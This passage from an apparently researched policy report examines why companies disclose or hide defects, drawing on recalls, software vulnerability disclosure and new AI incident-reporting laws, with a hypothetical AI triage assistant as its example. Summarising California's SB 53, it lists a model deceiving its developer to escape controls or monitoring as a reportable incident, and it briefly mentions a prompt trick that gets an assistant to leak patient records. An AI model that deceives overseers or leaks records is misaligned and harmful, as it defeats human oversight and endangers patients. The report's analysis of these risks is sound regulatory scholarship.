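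Three companies filed over half of the late reports, which concerned only 13 devices. This suggests that late reporting has more to do with particular companies' habits or systems than with a motive that all makers share. The researchers could not determine why companies were late or whether the delays harmed patients. They suggested that more active FDA enforcement could deter late reporting, according to MedTech Dive. The law allows civil fines for a reporting failure only if it is significant or knowing, or if it endangers public health.

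In the device figures, about 7% of the reports of deaths were demonstrably late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause of delay, reports of deaths should be late most often, because deaths bring the largest claims. But *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that drug companies were more likely to delay reports that involved a death, although they filed over 90% of all reports within the 15-day limit. A death can also take longer to investigate, so neither result settles whether fear of lawsuits is the main cause.

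### Who starts a recall, and when

*Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) compared car recalls that manufacturers began themselves with those that NHTSA prompted. NHTSA tended to prompt the larger recalls and those of older models. This pattern fits the prediction that a company becomes less willing to recall a product as past harm accumulates. It also fits the simpler explanation that large recalls cost more and carmakers have less to gain from pleasing the owners of old cars.

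*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert et al., 2017) found that carmakers took longer on average to recall vehicles when the problem was more severe, and that investors punished delay. A severe defect may take longer to diagnose, but it also brings larger claims, so it is unclear from the study whether carmakers were being careful or were reluctant to recall.

Carmakers also seem to watch one another's recalls. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee et al., 2022) examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that almost three-quarters of them came in clusters. The share price of the company that opened a cluster fell by up to 67% more than the share prices of the companies that followed. A carmaker that knows of a defect may therefore gain by waiting for a competitor to announce a recall first. Some clusters might have another cause, such as a defective part that several carmakers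 share.

### How investors react to recalls

Researchers disagree about how much a recall costs a company's shareholders. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) studied drug and car recalls and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products, which suggested that a recall badly damages a company's reputation. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected problems in the sample, and found little evidence of a significant loss. The evidence that investors severely punish honest carmakers is therefore weak.

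A recall can also hurt suppliers that did nothing wrong. *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) studied 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each between 2010 and 2016. It matched the 11 carmakers involved with 46 listed suppliers, giving 896 pairs. On the day of the announcement, a supplier's shares fell by an average of 0.40% relative to what the market's movement would predict, which would be a loss of $20 million for a supplier worth $5 billion.

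The loss was greater for suppliers that depended more on the recalling carmaker for revenue, so it probably reflected fear of lost orders rather than lawsuits. Over three days the average fall was no longer statistically significant, so the effect was either short-lived or hard to measure. The study left out recalls that a supplier had caused, such as Takata's, so it does not measure what a supplier loses by admitting its own mistake.

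An AI developer could similarly lose fees if a customer announced a recall, even if the base model was sound. That would give the developer a small reason to prefer fixing a defect quietly to announcing it. The effect may be weaker for software. Pupovac and colleagues found that investors reacted less harshly to software recalls, which carmakers can often carry out over the internet, though few of the 27 recalls can have been of that kind.

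### Separating liability from the duty to report

No published study appears to separate the effect of liability on disclosure from that of reporting duties. Comparing states that changed their liability laws at different times would hold the federal reporting duty constant, but there would be no unaffected group for comparison because companies normally recall products nationwide. If Texas made it easier to sue carmakers, for example, the change would affect recalls in Ohio too.

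Medical devices offer a rough alternative test of whether fear of liability is the main cause of late reports. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval shields a device from most claims under state law that its design or warnings were inadequate. Many devices in the highest risk class go through that process, while those in the lowest generally do not. Everhart and colleagues found that, among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest class and 6.9% for the lowest. If fear of liability were the main cause, the highest class should have had the lower rate.

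This is weak evidence against the theory, because the classes differ in many other ways and most of the late reports concerned a few devices. The liability shield is also incomplete, since some courts let patients sue a maker for failing to report problems to the FDA as required.

A more basic problem is that recall records omit defects that companies never disclosed. Takata and GM are in the records only because they eventually failed to keep their defects hidden. Suppose companies discover 100 defects, report 70 on time and 20 late, and hide 10. The regulator sees 90 reports, of which 22% are late. If a new law then frightens the companies into hiding the 20 they would have reported late, the regulator sees 70 reports, all on time, so reporting appears to improve even though companies disclose fewer defects.

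### How far the comparison with AI holds

Evidence about the cost of recalls applies poorly to hosted models, because a developer can secretly fix a defect in a model it hosts, which a carmaker can rarely do with its cars. The closest precedent is GM's redesigned ignition switch of 2006, which made new cars safer at little cost but helped hide the danger in the old ones. A reporting duty for AI would therefore have to cover corrections as well as recalls. The CPSC's rules already list safety-related design changes among the information a company should evaluate.

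The evidence about suppliers and their customers applies better to AI. Carmakers relied on Takata's test reports much as a triage firm relies on a developer's published evaluations. The triage firm can test for defects more quickly, since it can send a hosted model a thousand asthma cases in an afternoon, whereas Takata's propellant took years to decay. The firm could catch a false claim about missed emergencies if it thought to check, but its test results would stay valid only until the developer next changed the model.

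## What does software show, where makers have rarely been liable?

Software makers and outside researchers publish tens of thousands of security flaws every year, even though customers can rarely make a software maker pay for the harm a flaw causes.

Several things have kept software makers' liability low. Software licences usually supply the program "as is" and cap damages, often at what the customer paid. The economic loss rule stops most American customers from suing outside the contract over purely financial losses. A criminal who exploited the flaw is often the direct cause of the harm, so the maker can blame someone else. The EU's new strict liability rules do not generally apply to software already on the market.

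The condition worked out earlier predicts that a maker whose liability share is close to zero will stay silent about a flaw, but it assumes that the maker can keep the flaw secret. Anyone who buys an ordinary program can run it on their own computer, take it apart and look for flaws without the maker's help. If an outsider is going to publish the flaw anyway, the maker may lose sales whatever it does and can only decide whether to have a fix ready.

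### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to get past a system's security. For example, the clinic group's booking software might let a stranger read patients' appointments. Researchers who discover a vulnerability usually report it through a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

1. The researcher writes privately to the company that makes the software and explains how to reproduce the flaw. If the company does not answer, or if the flaw affects many companies, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which finds the right people and passes the report on.
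2. The company reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the researcher sets one. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's research team Project Zero after 90, even if the company has no fix.
4. The company writes and tests a patch. Everyone involved keeps quiet in the meantime, because criminals could use the details.
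5. The company or another authorised body gives the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
6. The company publishes the patch together with an advisory that lists the affected versions. Customers install the patch, and those who missed the news can use scanning tools that look for the numbered flaw on their computers.

The procedure starts with a private report to the company and ends with public disclosure. The deadline matters most when the company would rather do nothing, because the public will learn of the defect whether or not the company has fixed it.

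Supply chains slow the last step. The maker of a component may patch it months before the companies that build on it pass the patch to their own customers. Project Zero therefore began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the 90 days end. It gives no technical details, but companies downstream learn that they should expect a patch.

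### Does publication speed up patches?

The best-known evidence is more than 20 years old. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimated how the chance of a patch changed once a flaw became public. It combined records from CERT/CC, which normally gave makers time before publishing a flaw, with records from SecurityFocus, a website where many flaws became public as soon as someone posted them.

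Public disclosure made makers 137% more likely to release a patch at any given time. For example, if a maker had a 2% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 4.7% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 21. That is close to the paper's own estimate that instant disclosure brings a patch almost 29 days sooner. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports an effect of about the same size.

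Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code secret. Makers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with makers and gave them useful analysis. So a coordinator seems to help in ways other than threatening to publish.

The result depends on statistical adjustments. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long the flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched and said the raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. But flaws that people publish at once may differ from those they report privately, for instance in severity, so the raw curves don't settle the question either. The study also predates most automatic updates and cloud services, so its 29-day figure should not be applied to companies today.

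### What investors make of a published flaw

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, collected reports of vulnerabilities from national newspapers and industry sources and compared each maker's share price with the price predicted from the market's movement. On average, a maker lost about 0.6% of its value, or $0.86 billion, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the paper. These figures imply an average company value of over $140 billion, so very large firms dominate the dollar amount.

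Share prices fell further if the flaw was severe or the maker had no patch ready, but not if an outsider rather than the maker had found the flaw. Investors therefore gave makers a reason to prepare a patch before publication but no reward for being the first to disclose a flaw. A summary listed under Telang's name concludes that makers do better to fix a flaw in a new version without disclosing it.

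That advice assumes nobody notices the quiet fix. The study could not test this assumption because it covered only flaws that reached the news. The losses may also be smaller now that flaws are so common.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

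Fixes have not kept pace with reports of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed, although some of the others had probably been reported only recently.

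A disclosure deadline speeds up a patch only if someone has time to write one. A volunteer who receives 50 valid reports in a month will miss most of the deadlines, and publishing the unpatched flaws then helps attackers before anyone else. Delays are also more dangerous than they used to be. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups warned Congress in a letter that AI is "collapsing the window between the discovery of a weakness and its use".

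The public bodies that spread information about vulnerabilities have cut back. The American standards agency NIST generally used to add context, such as severity, to recorded vulnerabilities, but now does so for only some. Michael Daniel, who runs a group of companies that share information about cyberattacks, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the federal cybersecurity agency also sends fewer alerts. He attributed both changes to lower "staffing and dollars".

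### Silent patches and paid silence

When a software maker patches a flaw without announcing it, attackers can still work out the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one. Customers who don't know about the flaw may think the update is routine and put it off for weeks.

Companies can also pay researchers to keep quiet about flaws. Bug bounty programmes reward outsiders who report flaws, but many forbid them to publish without permission. Such programmes encourage people to look for flaws but remove the threat of publication that makes companies act. A researcher who wants the reward may have to wait indefinitely to publish.

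In 2016 two hackers stole data about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements. It told the public a year later, after a change of chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. He received probation. The case is weak evidence about ordinary bounties, because the hackers were criminals rather than honest researchers, but it shows how easily a company can use a bounty to hide a breach.

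### Log4j and the components nobody had listed

Disclosure to the public can also fail because the people at risk do not know that a warning concerns them. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. On 24 November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud company told them that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. In the game Minecraft, typing the line into the chat was enough.

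Attackers had begun using the flaw by 1 December. It became public on 9 December, and Apache released a corrected version within about a day. The first correction was incomplete, and Apache issued several more that month.

The maintainers of Log4j had no financial reason to hide the flaw, because they gave the software away under a licence that disclaims liability. They fixed it in about two weeks, but reaching the users was difficult. Google engineers who traced the affected Java packages found that more than 80% of them did not use Log4j directly, but depended on it through a chain of other packages. A hospital could therefore know about the flaw without knowing that its own appointment system was affected. In July 2022 a US government review board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

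One partial remedy is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. A clinic with such lists for all its products could search them for Log4j in minutes. A list naming the base model and version used in the triage assistant would help in the same way if the developer published a warning about asthma. OpenAI's old publicity clause would have made such a list awkward to publish.

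Log4j also shows that the order in which people hear about a flaw can be contentious. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had told Apache about the flaw without promptly telling the ministry.

### Delta and CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and says it lost more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October.

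Delta's contract with CrowdStrike limits CrowdStrike's liability to an amount in the "single-digit millions", less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. TechTarget reported that proof of gross negligence or wilful misconduct would override the limit, in which case CrowdStrike might owe a hundred times as much. The case therefore depends on how careless CrowdStrike was, and Delta would bear almost the whole loss if the carelessness was ordinary.

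Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update with hardly any testing and sent it to all customers at once instead of starting with a few. CrowdStrike replies that the poor state of Delta's own systems delayed its recovery, while American and United were running again much sooner. It also argued that the contract and Georgia law limit what Delta can recover, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

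In May 2025 the judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. A computer trespass claim also survived, while Delta withdrew its product liability claim. In finding the allegations sufficient, the judge noted that CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Lawyers advising companies after future failures will remember that a frank apology helped a large claim survive.

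The two companies were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's annual report. No one yet knows whether the court will enforce the cap.

Others who lost money have recovered little from CrowdStrike. Airline passengers sued it directly, but CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court had ruled against them. The court held that federal airline law blocks state claims related to airline services, even against a company that is not an airline. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the judgment in May. A court also dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders. The company has offered settlements to some customers, but it calls the amounts immaterial and expects its insurers to cover them.

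Seven of United's own insurers paid for its losses, and United is suing an eighth, Homesite, over a $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). As in the triage example, the downstream companies and their insurers have so far borne most of the loss.

CrowdStrike still recorded about $178 million in expenses from the incident over two financial years, after insurance, far more than the cap in Delta's contract. A cap on liability to one customer does not cover the other costs of a public failure, so even a company with contracts that cap its liability has a reason to avoid such failures.

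The CrowdStrike dispute is weaker evidence about disclosure. The company explained its mistake in detail within weeks, but it had little choice, because screens in airports around the world were showing blue error messages. If an AI triage assistant misjudged one emergency in a hundred, the errors would be much harder to notice, so its maker would be under less pressure to explain them.

### The SolarWinds case

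In 2020 the public learned that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It alleged that they had knowingly overstated the company's security, and it cited internal messages and presentations as evidence.

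Security chiefs feared that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and that people in their position would stop writing down vulnerabilities, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Their fear resembles what lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues about reports after cyberattacks. But it was a prediction, and nobody seems to have measured whether security staff wrote less.

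The court dismissed most of the case in July 2024. A narrow fraud claim about certain security disclosures survived, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped the rest of the case on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), calls this an exercise of discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

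The case therefore brought security chiefs relief but set no rule for future cases. The surviving claim also suggests that it is dangerous to make a reassuring public statement that an internal document contradicts. A company can avoid this danger by making no public claims about security, much as the large AI developers make few promises about their models.

### A law that protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 takes the opposite approach and protects American companies that share information about cyber threats with each other or with the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), nobody can sue a private company for sharing or receiving such information if it follows the Act's procedures. The Act also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public records laws, according to the Congressional Research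 Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

The protection covers only sharing, so a customer can still sue over the flaw itself. The Act does not require anyone to share, or require a company that receives a warning to pass it on or do anything about it.

The information must also concern security. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) include a security vulnerability, meaning anything about a system that could help someone defeat a security control. A warning that a patient could make the triage assistant reveal other patients' records by typing a certain instruction would probably qualify. A warning that the assistant underestimates asthma attacks would not, because no one is defeating a security control. The Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share but would benefit from an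 update.

Congress has accidentally tested what happens without the protection. The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that more short extensions followed, one retroactive to the original expiry. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting.

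This is one well-placed person's impression. Companies that already had contracts and habits of sharing also had little reason to stop for six weeks, especially if they expected Congress to restore the protection. Still, the impression suggests that established sharing depends less on legal immunity than the business groups implied in their letter.

The Act's latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, is blocking a long renewal unless it limits how the government may press social media companies to remove posts.

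### Low liability or outside pressure?

The software industry shows that companies can disclose flaws in large numbers without being liable for them, but not that low liability causes disclosure. Arora and colleagues compared flaws within the industry, where liability was low throughout, and found that makers still acted faster once a flaw was public, which suggests that they were responding to outside pressure.

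Low liability may nevertheless make the pressure easier to accept. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October 2026. If announcing each flaw had brought $1 million in claims, the month would have cost Microsoft over $1.4 billion and given it a strong reason to describe its patches more vaguely. Liability might also have led software makers to sell safer programs, which a count of published flaws cannot show.

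A better test would change liability without changing the outside pressure. The EU's new Directive comes close to this for software that can injure people, but the Cyber Resilience Act is imposing reporting duties on software makers over the same period, so researchers will struggle to separate the effects of the two laws.

### How AI models differ

Outsiders can take apart a program on their own computers, compare the old version with the new one and keep a copy to prove what it used to do. They can't do any of this with a hosted AI model, though they can send it questions if the terms of service allow that kind of testing. A developer that silently corrects a hosted model is therefore less likely to be found out than a software maker that silently patches a program.

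This problem first arose in cloud software. Providers long gave no CVE number to a flaw they had fixed on their own servers, because customers had nothing to install. In June 2024 Microsoft said it would start publishing CVEs for critical flaws of this kind anyway. Customers can use such a notice to check whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. The clinic group would similarly need one to find the patients whom the assistant had wrongly told to wait.

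AI failures are also harder to reproduce, which the second step of coordinated disclosure requires. If a model misjudges a certain kind of message one time in a hundred, a developer that tries the message 50 times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A developer could therefore reject a correct report in good faith, or deliberately stop after 50 attempts to justify rejecting it.

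AI models also usually can't be patched as cleanly as ordinary software. A programmer can close the hole in the booking software and show that it is closed. Retraining the triage assistant might reduce missed asthma emergencies from 1% to 0.3% but make it worse at recognising something else. The researcher and the developer might then disagree about whether the flaw still exists, and a 90-day deadline works badly if nobody can say what counts as a fix.

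Early disclosure is easier to defend for some AI defects than for software vulnerabilities. Researchers keep software vulnerabilities secret until there is a patch because criminals could exploit them. The same reason applies to a trick that makes a clinic's AI assistant reveal patients' records, but not to an error that makes the assistant underestimate asthma, which criminals couldn't exploit. The developer could warn every clinic the day it discovered the error, and patients would be safer even if the correction took months.

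## What must AI companies report, and to whom?

AI companies must already report some dangers to regulators in the EU and California, mostly security flaws that attackers are exploiting, accidents that have hurt someone, and risks of catastrophe. The EU's broader duties, which would cover a flaw like the triage assistant's before it hurts anyone, begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

### When the EU's duties begin

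Most of the AI Act's reporting duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its makers intend it for a listed use, such as hiring, or if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

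The triage assistant may belong to both groups. The list includes systems for emergency patient triage, and software that helps decide a patient's treatment often counts as a medical device. The amended Act sets both dates but does not specify which applies to a system in both groups.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If retraining counts as a significant change, a fine-tuner that retrains the assistant to correct the asthma flaw takes on the full set of duties, which it would avoid by leaving the assistant unchanged.

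The rules for general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, have applied since August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same day, but a country has to set up its authority before it can use them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

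### What companies must tell their customers

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to give the companies that build on its model up-to-date documentation. This must provide a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's licence, its number of parameters and the origin of its training data, but not known flaws or test results. The developer must record its test results but has to show them only to regulators, and only on request.

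A developer that knows its model understates asthma attacks could therefore argue that it has supplied everything on the list. The triage firm could reply that the list is only a minimum, and that understanding a model's limitations requires knowing about its dangerous errors. The firm's argument seems stronger, but the firm could make it only after learning of the flaw.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these rules, asks developers to answer a customer's request for further information within 14 days in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories should not count on a presumption of conformity, which would mean that regulators assume they comply with the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that following the Code brings this presumption, but the preamble to the Omnibus states that such codes "do not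 grant a presumption of conformity". Signatories can still cite the Code to help show that they comply.

Developers who release open-weight models under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Omnibus also adds a more explicit duty to disclose flaws. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". But the maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis might be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines under which a bare disclaimer does not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials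 suggest high-risk uses. It is unclear whether regulators would judge the opt-out from disclosure as strictly.

That duty covers complete AI systems. A company that supplies only a model must instead agree in writing with the maker of the high-risk system on what information and technical access it will provide. The agreement could require prompt warnings about flaws, but the Act leaves the details to the companies. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models, so a triage firm that downloaded DeepSeek's R1 would apparently need an agreement with DeepSeek in addition to the model's MIT licence, which does not require DeepSeek to provide any information.

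A company that breaks either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company selling a hiring tool that uses outside models may struggle to get the technical information it needs to prove that it complies with the Act. The paper draws on work with one bank's software and compliance teams on the design of a hypothetical tool, so it does not show how often developers withhold information.

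The fine-tuner must state the assistant's accuracy in the instructions it gives its own customers. If it has reason to think that the assistant breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct or withdraw the assistant and inform the clinics. If the assistant endangers health or safety, the fine-tuner must also tell the regulator immediately. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

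### What must travel back up the supply chain

The clinic group in the example is a deployer, which the Act defines as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think normal use may endanger people must stop using the system. It must also inform the regulator and either the system's provider, here the fine-tuner, or its distributor. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, and then the distributor or importer and the regulator. The deployer must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, which should help investigators find the cause. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms that deployers' duties begin on the two postponed dates.

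The AI Act does not clearly require the fine-tuner to pass the warning on to the developer. Twenty firms could each discover that the same base model misjudges asthma and correct their own products without the developer ever hearing of it. Developers need such reports because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, they cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone builds their model into a product.

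The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products that contain software, requires this kind of report for security flaws. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maker and share any fix it has written. This duty might apply to a flaw that lets someone extract patients' records from the base model, but not to the asthma error. The Act also excludes medical devices and many services that run only on a website, so it may not cover the assistant.

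A fine-tuner can also report a developer that withholds information. The European Commission opened a channel for such complaints in July 2026 (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). It treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, so a small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its only product depends. Individual employees can use a separate anonymous channel.

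### What regulators must hear

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed to an incident. It normally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone died and two if the incident involved disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It can send an incomplete report first.

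During an investigation, the provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later attempts to find the cause. This rule restricts silent patches. For example, the fine-tuner could not retrain the assistant as part of its inquiry and only then report the collapse, because nobody else could test the version that gave the advice.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. So although the article itself was not postponed, it seems to have no practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked for comments on how to apply Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) said the final guidance was expected to apply from August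 2026, but it does not appear to have been published.

For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only about breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries fall under the EU's medical device law, which already has similar deadlines. That law also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm, so it can require a report about a near miss when the AI Act does not.

Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. This duty has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Act requires only that they report "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice adds deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious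 harm. The Code also asks developers to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and to tell customers how to report them. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Security flaws have much shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The Act provides for fines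 of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but the article that sets them does not apply until December 2027.

### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

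The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

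A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A model that gives 100 asthma patients bad advice on 100 different days falls well outside this definition. Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

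Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

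At the federal level, companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor may learn of flaws that a company would not have disclosed, but the announced deadlines do not require anyone to tell customers or the public about them.

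### What the public hears

Most of these reports stay with the authorities. EU regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and California exempts incident reports from requests under its public records law. The state's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. No regulator appears to have published a count of reports or fines under these AI laws.

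The public does receive some general information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and all covered developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. The Code of Practice calls for developers to publish summaries of their safety reports where this helps reduce systemic risk. When the AI Office finds a violation in one of the AI systems it supervises, it must publish its decision and name the company. It mainly supervises products whose maker also trained the model, so a decision about an independent fine-tuner would normally come from a national authority.

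The table sets out the main duties. "2027/28" stands for 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

| Duty | Known flaw or actual harm? | Who must be told? | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: developer's documentation | Known limitations | Partner | None fixed | August 2025 |
| AI Act: original maker of a system that becomes high-risk | Known flaw | Partner | None fixed | 2027/28 |
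| AI Act: provider of a high-risk system | Known flaw | Partner and regulator | Immediately, if dangerous | 2027/28 |
| AI Act: deployer | Both | Partner and regulator | Without undue delay; immediately after harm | 2027/28 |
| AI Act: provider's incident reports | Actual harm or legal breach | Regulator | 2, 10 or 15 days | In effect 2027/28 |
| AI Act: developer of a systemic-risk model | Actual harm or legal breach | Regulator | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2025 |
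| Cyber Resilience Act: attacks and severe incidents | Exploited flaw or security incident | Regulator and users | 24 and 72 hours | September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: flawed component | Known security flaw | Partner | None fixed | December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly actual harm | Regulator | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly actual harm | Regulator | 72 hours | January 2027 |

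### The triage assistant before anyone is hurt

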